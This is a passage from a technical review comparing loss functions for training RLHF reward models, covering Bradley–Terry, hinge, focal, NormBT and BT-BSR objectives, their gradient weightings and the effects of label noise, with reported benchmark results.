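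Nobody can observe the true reward, so the argument needs an assumption about annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the two true rewards are further apart. They then prove that a model that agrees with the annotations on at least a share 1 − δε of pairs, where ε is below 0.15, agrees with the true order on at least

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of them, where κ limits the share of pairs on which annotators are not reliable enough. The guarantee is weak. For a model that agrees with 95% of annotations, the most favourable choice of δ and ε guarantees only 11% agreement with the true order, even if κ is zero. Below about 94%, it guarantees nothing. The case for order consistency therefore rests more on the reasoning about best-of-N sampling than on this bound.

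If only the order matters, developers can ignore the pairing and train a classifier with pointwise cross-entropy, using its output before the final logistic function as the score. The classifier learns how likely a response is to beat the kind of response it is compared with in the data. Whenever it classifies both responses in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly.

The team compared the two approaches on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. The responses came from three base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. Existing reward models acted as annotators, which let the team set the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They also varied how they sampled the responses and used between 5,000 and 40,000 annotations. They repeated every run with five random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

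The reward models were small, and each turned an embedding, a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response, into a score. One was a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry objective, another was the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and the third was a classifier made of decision trees. The team used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, then used the reward model that had supplied the labels to measure how much the pick improved on the base model.

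The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. But the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At an intermediate level of label quality, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

Liu and colleagues found the reverse with Gemma 2 27B, where pointwise cross-entropy scored 6.2 points lower than the logistic loss. Both objectives give the right order in the three-response example, so the difference presumably comes from something the ideal case leaves out, possibly label quality. Most pairs in that experiment compared the best of five responses with the worst, so they probably had fewer wrong labels than random pairs. Sun and colleagues also found that the Bradley–Terry objective did better when labels were clean.

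The agreement also depends on how responses are paired. In the simulated experiments, both responses in a pair usually came at random from the same language model, so each was compared with a typical response. In a dataset drawn from more than one source, some responses may be compared with much stronger alternatives than others, and pointwise cross-entropy does not adjust for that.

The two studies also differed in the size of the reward models, whether training could change the underlying language model, and how they measured success. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we cannot tell which of them reversed the result. Still, the results show that neither objective is better in all conditions.

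### How different the alternatives are

The classification view also explains why DPO has so many variants. Tang and colleagues show that almost any function with a negative slope at zero gives a usable training method. This family includes DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses hinge loss. They also added the exponential, the squared hinge and the Savage loss, σ(−d)², which nobody had used for this purpose. The Savage loss was already known to be robust to outliers.

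They then compared all six on summarisation. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled a set of human comparisons and later judged the results, so the experimenters knew the preferences training was supposed to recover. Every loss reached a similar peak win rate at a similar distance from the starting model. The best value of β, the constant that multiplies the gap, was about 1 for squared error and squared hinge and about 10 for the others. In a second experiment, the team trained on the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. The peaks were again similar, and the choice of β appeared to matter more than the choice of loss.

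The values of β differ because, for small gaps, every smooth loss behaves roughly like squared error with β multiplied by |φ″(0)/φ′(0)|. This factor is 1 for squared error and ½ for the logistic loss, so at the same β the logistic loss holds a model less tightly to its starting point. Comparing losses at one shared β would partly measure this difference in scale, which tuning can remove.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes an algebraic procedure for deciding whether two methods differ. It breaks each method into a score for each response, a weight for each pair and a function applied to the gap between the pair's scores. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms, and ten of those 25 methods, including DPO, share one form. Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they lead to the same ordering, but notes that equivalent methods can still have different gradients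 and produce different model weights after training.

The results don't fully match that definition. DPO and its label-smoothed version, cDPO, are in the same class, while IPO and SLiC-HF are in others, although all four agree on the order of a single pair. The standard form includes the function applied to the gap, so two losses can count as different even when they lead to the same ordering. The procedure also requires this function to be strictly monotone, which squared error is not, yet it lists IPO as reducible. Gaikwad's worked example compares the score gaps of DPO and SPPO, a method derived from game theory, but not the functions applied to those gaps. The analysis supports the suspicion that many methods differ more in their derivation than in their content, but it does not settle whether the logistic loss and squared error would rank responses alike.

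Its rule about weights is that a method does not reduce to the logistic loss if it gives different weights to different pairs of responses to the same prompt. The loss scaled by preference strength does this, so by this test it is a different objective. That agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the strength weights reversed the preferred order.

### Is a ReLU loss better founded?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim in *RePO* that hinge loss has a better theoretical basis than logistic loss. RePO is a variant of SimPO that keeps the length-averaged scores but applies the loss max(0, γ − d) to the gap d. This is the ReLU of γ − d, or hinge loss with a margin of γ.

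The error count is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 otherwise. Its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it, is a constant times max(0, −d) over a limited range of gaps d. Wu and colleagues conclude that minimising this envelope gives the same solutions as minimising the number of errors, and point out that the logistic loss is not the envelope.

The envelope is correct, but it has no margin. Its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at a gap of zero, so it fails the condition for classification calibration. For the 70% pair, the average loss is 0.7 · max(0, −d) + 0.3 · max(0, d), which is lowest when the two scores tie (d = 0). A reward model that gave every response the same score would have zero loss on any dataset. The equivalence with the error count holds only because ties count as correct in the theorem's error count.

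In practice RePO uses a positive margin. This moves the corner away from zero and makes the loss classification-calibrated, but the loss is then no longer the convex envelope, so the theorem does not apply. When Wu and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 1, performance rose and then fell, so the zero-margin version that the theorem describes was not the best. Gao and Zhou prove that RePO's loss with a margin is inconsistent for shared scores, while the logistic loss is consistent.

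RePO can still work well. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, its length-adjusted win rate was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than SimPO's in four set-ups. Win rates for generated text are weak evidence of a reward model's accuracy. The ReLU also does not seem to be the main cause of RePO's good results. SLiC-HF uses the same kind of hinge loss, but it does not average over the length of the response and it adds a term that favours the chosen response. It scored 6 to 24 points below RePO. Changing how the score is defined apparently made much more difference than replacing the logistic function with a ReLU.

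### What the theory leaves open

The consistency results for the logistic loss assume that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, but real preferences may not. Suppose B is the same answer as C with an obvious mistake corrected, and A is written in another style. People might prefer B to C 95% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and A to B 55% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But with equally many judgments of each pair, the logistic loss gives A a score of 1.06, B a score of 1.43 and C a score of 0. It ranks responses by their total share of wins, and B ranks above A because it beats C so often. Accuracy falls from a possible 70% to 66.7%. Hinge loss, which did worst under the Bradley–Terry model, does slightly better here because it ties A and B. Gao and Zhou note that Duchi and colleagues had already found the logistic, exponential and hinge losses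 all inconsistent in a more general ranking problem.

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers the same gaps however often each pair appears, but the gaps from hinge loss can change with those frequencies. In the first three-response example, tripling the number of comparisons between B and C would make hinge loss separate those two and tie A with B instead. When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the logistic ordering can also depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

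Sun and colleagues tried the unusual approach of comparing responses to different prompts. This improved their reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When they used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt, reward models trained on comparisons within a prompt often didn't help choose better responses, and training on comparisons across prompts improved them substantially. The benefit was smaller when they used the best and worst responses instead. Their annotators were reward models, which can compare any two responses by subtracting scores. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

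Theory and practice differ most in the amount of data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to score a new response by its resemblance to others, and two losses with the same ideal ordering may generalise differently. They may also behave differently once the model orders every training pair correctly, when the labels no longer keep the score gaps under the logistic loss finite.

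*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of a trained reward model into a part due to limited data and a part due to the network's inability to represent the true reward. Both are zero in the ideal argument. The paper's bounds on the total error are too loose to compare two losses. For a reward with smoothness 2 (in the paper's notation) and 1,000 input dimensions, doubling the number of pairs reduces the main term of the bound by only about 0.1%.

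Still, one of their results is a useful bound on the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest. If people may be close to evenly split between the best response and its alternatives, cutting the squared error of the scores to one eighth only halves the bound. If people almost always clearly prefer the best response, the same improvement cuts the bound to about one eighth. The bound holds for any method of estimating the scores, so clear preferences should help whichever loss developers use.

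## How each loss weights pairs during training

In practice, a reward model sees each preference pair only once or twice, and training usually stops long before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss therefore affects the result through how heavily it weights each pair during training, whereas with unlimited data the location of its minimum would matter most.

### The gradient for one pair

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and φ(d) for the loss on a pair with score gap d. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

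φ′(d) · ∇d,

where ∇d is the gradient of the gap with respect to θ. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each pair contributes a push of −φ′(d) · ∇d. The vector ∇d points in the direction that widens the gap fastest. It depends on the model and the two responses but not on the loss. The loss contributes only the number −φ′(d), which is the weight of the pair.

For the logistic loss, φ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), so the weight is 1 − σ(d). This is the probability that the model gives to the label being the other way round. The same calculation gives these weights for other losses:

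| Loss | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Margin squared error, m = 1 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Tempered log, t = −1 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Logistic scaled by a strength of 3 | 2.64 | 1.50 | 0.36 |

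The learning rate can offset a constant factor in the weights, so the ratios within a row matter more than the sizes. The logistic loss gives a pair that is wrong by 2 about seven times the weight of a pair that is right by 2. For focal loss, the ratio is about 220. Hinge loss gives a tie the same weight as a bad mistake. Margin squared error has a negative weight at d = 2, so it pushes the two scores back together.

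Unlike the other losses, the tempered log with t = −1 gives almost no weight to badly misordered pairs. Its weight peaks at a gap of about 0.7.

The logistic weight is 0.5 when a pair's scores are tied, and it rises towards 1 as the model gets the pair more badly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reasonably calls this weighting "a form of implicit hard-example mining", but wrongly places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores.

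Focal loss with penalty makes a pair's weight jump at a gap of zero, because the loss's coefficient starts to fall there. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.50 for a pair barely in the wrong order and 1.19 for a pair barely in the right order. This is strange for a loss meant to discount easy pairs, although the weight drops back to its level under logistic loss by a gap of about 0.8 and falls quickly after that.

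Pointwise cross-entropy gives each pair two separate weights, 1 − σ(r⁺) for raising the chosen score and σ(r⁻) for lowering the rejected score. If both responses score 3, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly all of the push goes into lowering the rejected score. The two weights are equal only when r⁺ = −r⁻. All the other losses in the Gemma comparison push the two scores equally hard in opposite directions, and differ only in how hard they push. Pointwise cross-entropy finished last in that comparison by a wide margin.

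### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Focal loss emphasises hard pairs, which can include mislabelled ones. A pair can have a negative gap because the model is wrong or because the label is wrong, and the gap alone can't be used to tell which.

Suppose a model scores the better response higher by 2 on every pair, but 10% of the labels name the worse response. Correctly labelled pairs have d = 2 and mislabelled pairs have d = −2. The mislabelled pairs carry 45% of the total weight under the logistic loss, 96% under focal loss, 100% under hinge loss, and 1.5% under the tempered log.

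The tempered log offers this protection, but it also ignores correctly labeled pairs that the model gets wrong. In the Gemma comparison, it did well on Chat but poorly on Chat-Hard. That would fit a model that learns little from difficult pairs, though a single run is weak evidence.

### The first steps

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, point out that the score gaps are close to zero when training starts. With any of the losses, all pairs therefore start with nearly the same weight, −φ′(0). The first step moves the scoring head along the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses' vectors, and the loss affects only the length of that step.

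The losses' weights diverge slowly as the gaps spread out. While the gaps stay between −1 and 1, the logistic weight stays between 0.73 and 0.27, and the weight of hinge loss with m = 1 doesn't change. At Liu and colleagues' batch size, two passes through their data took only about 1,250 steps. A loss with a small margin or a moderate focal exponent may not have time to produce a very different model in such a short run.

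### What happens if training continues

Some losses also give the same result after very long training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Their result applies to a reward model if the layers beneath the scoring head are fixed. The gap is d = w · x, where w is the scoring head's weights and x is the chosen response's final vector minus the rejected response's. The theorem covers models without a constant term, which suits reward models because any constant in the score cancels out of the gap.

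The data are linearly separable if some w gives every training pair a positive gap. In that case the logistic loss has no minimum, since doubling w always lowers it further. Gradient descent makes w longer and longer, and the interesting question is which direction w points in, because the direction alone decides how the model orders responses. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

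where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates and w points along ŵ. This is the maximum-margin solution. Among all scoring heads of the same length, it has the largest gap on the pair where the gap is smallest.

Two correctly ordered pairs with gaps of 1 and 2 have logistic weights of 0.27 and 0.12, so the closer pair counts a little over twice as much. If w becomes ten times as long, the gaps become 10 and 20, and the closer pair counts about 22,000 times as much. As w keeps growing, only the pairs with the smallest gaps influence its direction.

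This depends only on how the loss behaves at large gaps. Soudry and colleagues require the weight to fall exponentially there, as it does for the logistic, exponential and focal losses. For focal loss with γ = 2, the weight at large gaps is about 3e^(−3d). Adding a margin of m multiplies the weight at large gaps by e^m, and scaling by preference strength multiplies it by s. These constant factors can change the remainder, but the log t term should still outgrow it, so all of these losses should eventually produce the same ordering.

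The theorem excludes hinge loss because its weight on every pair is exactly zero once every gap has reached m, and gradient descent then stops at whatever w it has reached. But if developers add a small enough penalty on the length of w, hinge loss also picks out the maximum-margin solution. This is the solution found by the hard-margin support vector machine, a classic method usually associated with hinge loss. Soudry and colleagues describe an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues, in which logistic loss with a vanishingly small penalty leads to the same direction. Under these conditions, hinge and logistic loss would order every new pair of responses identically.

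Margin squared error can behave differently because it has a minimum. If every pair can have a gap of exactly m, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest w that achieves this. The tempered log behaves as the theorem requires at large gaps but breaks another of its conditions, because its weight vanishes on badly misordered pairs and training can leave them misordered. Losses whose weight falls off more slowly, like a power of d, don't approach the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues attribute this result to follow-up work, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) finds that exponential tails also give the best rate of convergence. None of the replacements that Liu and colleagues tried has a power-law tail.

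### Why fine-tuning probably stops earlier

Reward models probably don't train long enough for this to explain the plateau. The distance between the direction of w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, t. The Gemma comparison ran for 1,250 steps, so halving the distance would take about 1.6 million steps, or 2,500 passes through the data.

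The theorem's other conditions may not hold either. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that data are very likely to be linearly separable when the vectors have far more entries than there are examples. But a language model's final vector has only a few thousand entries, and a preference dataset may have 80,000 pairs, some with contradictory labels. Training the whole network can make the pairs separable, but it also changes the vectors, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. Soudry and colleagues extend it to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer.

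The optimiser also affects which solution training approaches. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin solution with or without momentum. Adam, which is used to train most language models, had not done so after two million passes over the data.

The theory implies that if the final model misorders even one held-out pair, the logistic loss on the held-out data will eventually rise, because the loss on that pair increases as the scores grow. Accuracy can improve at the same time. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, and between epochs 50 and 4,000 its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Developers who stop training a reward model when its held-out loss starts to rise may therefore stop before accuracy has peaked.

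### NormBT

Besides the weight −φ′(d), the gradient has a second factor, ∇d, which is the same for every loss but can differ enormously between pairs. *When Distance Distracts* argues that this variation is a flaw in the usual objective and proposes a correction called NormBT.

For the scoring head, ∇d is simply x, the difference between the two final vectors. The size of the logistic update is therefore

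(1 − σ(d)) · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the representation distance between the responses. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, it makes a larger update for the pair whose responses have more different vectors.

This could be a problem for pairs like one in the paper, where the prompt asks for a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of n. The responses differ by one character, so one checks whether j is prime and the other checks whether n is prime. Only one program is correct, but their vectors are likely to be very close, which would make the update small. When the choice is between a refusal and a harmful answer, the vectors are far apart and the update is large, even though the choice is much easier.

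Distance affects the gap more strongly than the paper's formula suggests. An update along x of size η · (1 − σ(d)) · ‖x‖, where η is the learning rate, changes the pair's own gap by η · (1 − σ(d)) · ‖x‖². So at the same d, a pair with a tenth of the distance changes its gap a hundredth as fast through the scoring head alone.

For the layers beneath the head, the paper proves only an upper bound, and the proof assumes that two responses with similar final vectors also have similar gradients. That assumption seems roughly true in practice. The correlation between representation distance and the size of the full ∇d was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, and for Llama 3.2 3B it rose from 0.68 at the start to 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly equal gaps, the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

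NormBT multiplies the logistic loss on each pair by

μ / (‖x‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair with half the average distance counts double. Each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated average. Training treats the multiplier as a constant, since otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by moving the vectors apart. The function of d stays the same, and the method needs no extra annotation. It equalises the sizes of the updates to the head, but not their effect on the gaps, which still grows in proportion to the distance.

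The researchers trained two base models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, for one epoch on each of two datasets. One was a random sample of 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data. The other was the version of Liu and colleagues' data without the RewardBench overlap. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Base model and data | Average, logistic | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, logistic | Reasoning, NormBT |
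|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

The average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four cases. (The second row contains an error, because the four category scores for the logistic loss average 74.70, not 75.24. If the category scores are right, the gain there was 2.3 points.) Nearly all of the improvement came from Reasoning, where the mean gain of 5.3 points added 1.3 points to the average, since Reasoning makes up a quarter of it. Scores in the other categories rose in some cases and fell in others. For Llama on the Skywork data, Chat fell by 2.2 points and Safety by 1.1.

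The NormBT paper offers better evidence than most papers do for a new loss. It searched widely for the logistic loss's best learning rate and repeated the comparison on 40,000 pairs with five random seeds per method. NormBT raised the average score by 1.46 points, with an error of 0.61, and the Reasoning score by 5.16, with an error of 2.13. If those are standard errors, both gains are about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain them but can't be ruled out.

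The same experiments give more evidence about the older replacements. The team tested these on Unified-Feedback:

| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| Logistic with a margin | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| Logistic scaled by strength | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 69.95 | 74.39 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 76.96 |

None of the three replacements gave a consistent gain. The scaled loss, which here took its preference strengths from ratings, had also failed to help Wang and colleagues when they derived preferences from ratings. On Gemma, label smoothing did worst. The researchers suggest that it weakens every update, including the already small updates for close pairs. Adding NormBT's multiplier to the label-smoothed loss raised its score from 69.95 to 73.46.

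Gemma's score depends heavily on the details of the normalisation. Without the running average, it fell to 67.78, well below the logistic baseline. Representation distances drift during training, so dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall size of the updates. The drop may therefore reflect the learning rate as much as the balance between pairs. Measuring distance by the angle between the vectors gave 71.88, and averaging the vectors over all tokens before comparing them gave 69.68.

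In a best-of-N test with up to 402 responses per prompt, NormBT also chose better responses than the logistic model did, according to a larger reward model. That larger model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so its training preferences came from the same source as the two models' did.

One reason for caution about NormBT is that it increases the weight of pairs with a small representation distance, whether the difference is subtle and important or the responses are near-duplicates with a nearly random label. The team had removed pairs with identical ratings, which probably eliminated many of the nearly random labels, and it warns that noisier data may need extra handling. RewardBench also favors this correction, since its Reasoning category contains many near-identical programs. Finally, the models were small. A larger base model may already separate correct programs from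 buggy ones more clearly, which would leave less for NormBT to fix.

NormBT's success also suggests that reward models don't reach the maximum-margin regime. On fixed vectors, a multiplier for each pair should eventually stop affecting the ordering, just as preference strength should. If training normally reached that regime, NormBT would make little difference.

### Penalising the average score

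Hong and colleagues, who modify the objective in another way, trace poor generalisation to the length of the final vectors. The length of the scoring head stays close to its initial value of 1 during training, so the model widens the gaps between scores largely by lengthening the difference between the vectors. The vectors' lengths become more uneven as training goes on and behave differently on unfamiliar responses.

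Their method, BT-BSR, adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues say that this restrains individual responses with extreme scores, and they print a gradient proportional to each response's own score. But differentiating the formula gives a gradient that is proportional to the batch's average score and the same for every response in the batch, so an extreme score affects the gradient only by moving that average.

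The penalty mostly keeps the scores centred on zero. If the average of a pair's two scores has mean μ and variance v across prompts, the expected penalty for a batch of B unrelated pairs is λ(μ² + v/B). The penalty therefore discourages a general drift in the scores and, more weakly, differences in level between prompts. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount could remove both without changing the gap between any two responses, so the penalty doesn't favour one ordering over another. Like a temperature, it can only change the path that training takes.

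The first experiment used labels from an existing reward model, which stood in for the true preferences. The team trained models on 51,200 pairs and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material. For the hardest test, both the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses were new, and the measure was Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for the two smallest models:

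| Objective | Llama 3.2 1B, familiar (accuracy) | Llama 3.2 1B, new (τ) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, familiar (accuracy) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 81.3% | 0.507 | 84.2% | 0.557 |
| Hinge | 81.1% | 0.513 | 83.9% | 0.556 |
| Logistic plus pointwise cross-entropy | 80.3% | 0.494 | 83.3% | 0.520 |
| Logistic on normalised scores | 77.9% | 0.449 | 81.8% | 0.451 |
| BT-BSR | 81.3% | 0.521 | 84.2% | 0.557 |

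Hinge and logistic loss again performed almost equally well. BT-BSR improved Llama's τ on new material by 0.014, or about 0.7 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, and made practically no difference to Qwen. Hong and colleagues report that BT-BSR's advantage grew with model size.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, which reports accuracy separately for hard, normal and easy pairs:

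| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (logistic) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Increasing the penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs by up to 7.9 points, lowered it on easy pairs by up to 6.5, and left the overall score unchanged. Hong and colleagues justify this tradeoff by citing the RM-Bench developers, who found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning, while accuracy on easy pairs barely does. The steady change across three values of λ suggests that the tradeoff is real. The comparison with λ = 0 is less controlled because Hong and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' published checkpoint instead of training that model themselves.

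The team used the reward model with λ = 0.001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% after training against the logistic reward model. The paper's headline gain of 7% is this 0.6-point difference expressed in relative terms. Length changed far more, with the average response falling from 2,180 to 1,337, so the penalised reward model may have relied less on length as a sign of quality. In an earlier run, scored by the stand-in for the true preferences, the language model trained against BT-BSR kept improving, while the one trained against the logistic reward model stopped improving halfway through.

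### What a function of the gap can't do

The evidence for NormBT and BT-BSR comes from the teams that developed them, and *When Distance Distracts* doesn't include BT-BSR in its comparisons. Even so, the results suggest that the plateau occurs mainly with losses that only reshape φ(d). Any such loss gives the same weight to two pairs with the same gap, so if the model scores both pairs as ties, a one-character bug gets no more weight than a choice between two equally good greetings. NormBT can weight pairs with equal gaps differently by using the representation distance, and the scaled loss can do so by using preference strength.

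Losses that use more than the gap do not always improve accuracy. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, adding pointwise cross-entropy or normalising the scores made the models worse. BT-BSR changed which pairs the 8-billion-parameter model got right, but not how many. NormBT more clearly raised overall accuracy, by about a point and a half on small models, though nearly all of the gain was in one category.

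## What label noise does to training and to measured accuracy

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among the people who labelled OpenAI's training data. If many labels are wrong, they may limit accuracy so much that no change of loss can help.

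Wrong training labels can produce a worse model, and wrong test labels can give a good model a low score. The two effects often occur together, but a more robust loss can fix only the first.

### Random flips in the training labels

Suppose a share η of people prefer response A to response B, and someone then reverses each label with probability p. The share of labels that name A becomes

(1 − p)η + p(1 − η) = (1 − 2p)η + p.

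If each label is flipped at random with probability p, the share of labels that name A is (1 − 2p) times as far from one half as the share of people who prefer A. Random flips therefore move every preference towards one half, but the majority stays the same as long as p is below one half. For example, if 70% of people prefer A and p is 0.2, then 62% of the labels name A.

With unlimited labels, any classification-calibrated loss would still give A the higher score. The best gap under the logistic loss falls from 0.85 to 0.49 but stays positive. Random flips also keep the logistic loss's ranking the same when each response has one score across all its pairs, provided the data contain equally many judgments of each pair. The loss then ranks responses by their total share of wins, and the flips move all of these totals towards the middle by the same factor.

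When labels are limited, flips make preferences harder to learn. A flip rate of p multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2p, while chance variation in the labels stays about the same unless people were nearly unanimous. Learning the same preference therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

Flipped labels also make the losses behave more alike. At a flip rate of 30%, even a response that everyone prefers gets only 70% of the labels, so the reward gap that minimises the logistic loss is at most 0.85. The losses weight pairs more similarly when gaps are that small, as they are at the start of training. This no longer holds if the model sees the data often enough to memorise individual labels, because the gaps then keep growing.

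### An experiment with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, UltraFeedback has synthetic responses and labels, LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF is a set of safety comparisons. The team flipped 30% of the training labels at random and measured how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept:

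| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant" and write that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. But their figures are for models keeping 95% of their peak accuracy. For a model that peaks at 75%, that means a drop of nearly 4 points, more than the 1.5 points that separated the best seven loss functions in the Gemma comparison.

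Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak also makes models look more robust than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. A model with a peak of 70% would keep 71% of that peak even if it learned nothing from the noisy labels. If Llama 2 7B had peaked at 70% on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9% would mean an accuracy of 55%, and the model would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the other results still show considerable robustness, given that flipping 30% of the labels removes 60% of every majority's lead over the minority.

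The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the share of flipped labels rose, as the formula implies. They moved faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may already have more noise. Existing errors make added flips more harmful. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would leave 40% wrong, and the majority's lead would be a fifth of its size in clean data.

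For the model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. That doesn't mean the model became more accurate. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can have no calibration error if it always predicts the average label, which would make it useless for ranking.

### From annotator agreement to a ceiling on accuracy

Test labels can be wrong too. Suppose each test label is right with probability a, regardless of whether the model is right about that pair. A model that truly orders a share t of the pairs correctly will have a measured accuracy of

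ta + (1 − t)(1 − a) = (2a − 1)t + (1 − a).

The second term in the first expression comes from pairs where the model and the label make the same mistake. A perfect model has a measured accuracy of a, and any difference in true accuracy between two models is multiplied by 2a − 1 when measured.

Researchers rarely know a, but annotator agreement gives a rough estimate. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 73% for general instructions. If two annotators have the same accuracy and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

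a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73.

This gives a = 0.84. A perfect model would score 84%, and a true difference of 2 points would appear as 1.4 points. Detecting that difference would take about twice as many test pairs as with perfect labels.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Here are three sets of assumptions that all give 73% agreement:

| Assumption | Perfect model's score | Measured size of a true 2-point difference |
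|---|---|---|
| Both annotators are right 84% of the time, independently | 84% | 1.4 |
| One annotator is always right and the other, who labels the test, is right 73% of the time | 73% | 0.9 |
| Both are right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest | 73% | 2.0 if it lies in the clear pairs, 0 if it lies in the others |

The second case may be closer to the comparison between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers' labels would be 63% accurate, but if both groups were equally accurate, the labels would be 75% accurate.

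Agreement also varies with the pairs that people compare. Human judges agreed with each other 93% of the time when they evaluated trained language models for *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. An agreement rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy ceiling on another. The calculation also treats every disagreement as a mistake, although some people may want different things from a response.

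### Finding the wrong labels

That paper also tried to identify the wrong labels in HH-RLHF. It used ten reward models, trained from Llama 2 7B on the same data in different orders. For each training pair, it subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models, on average, still scored the rejected response higher after being trained to do the opposite.

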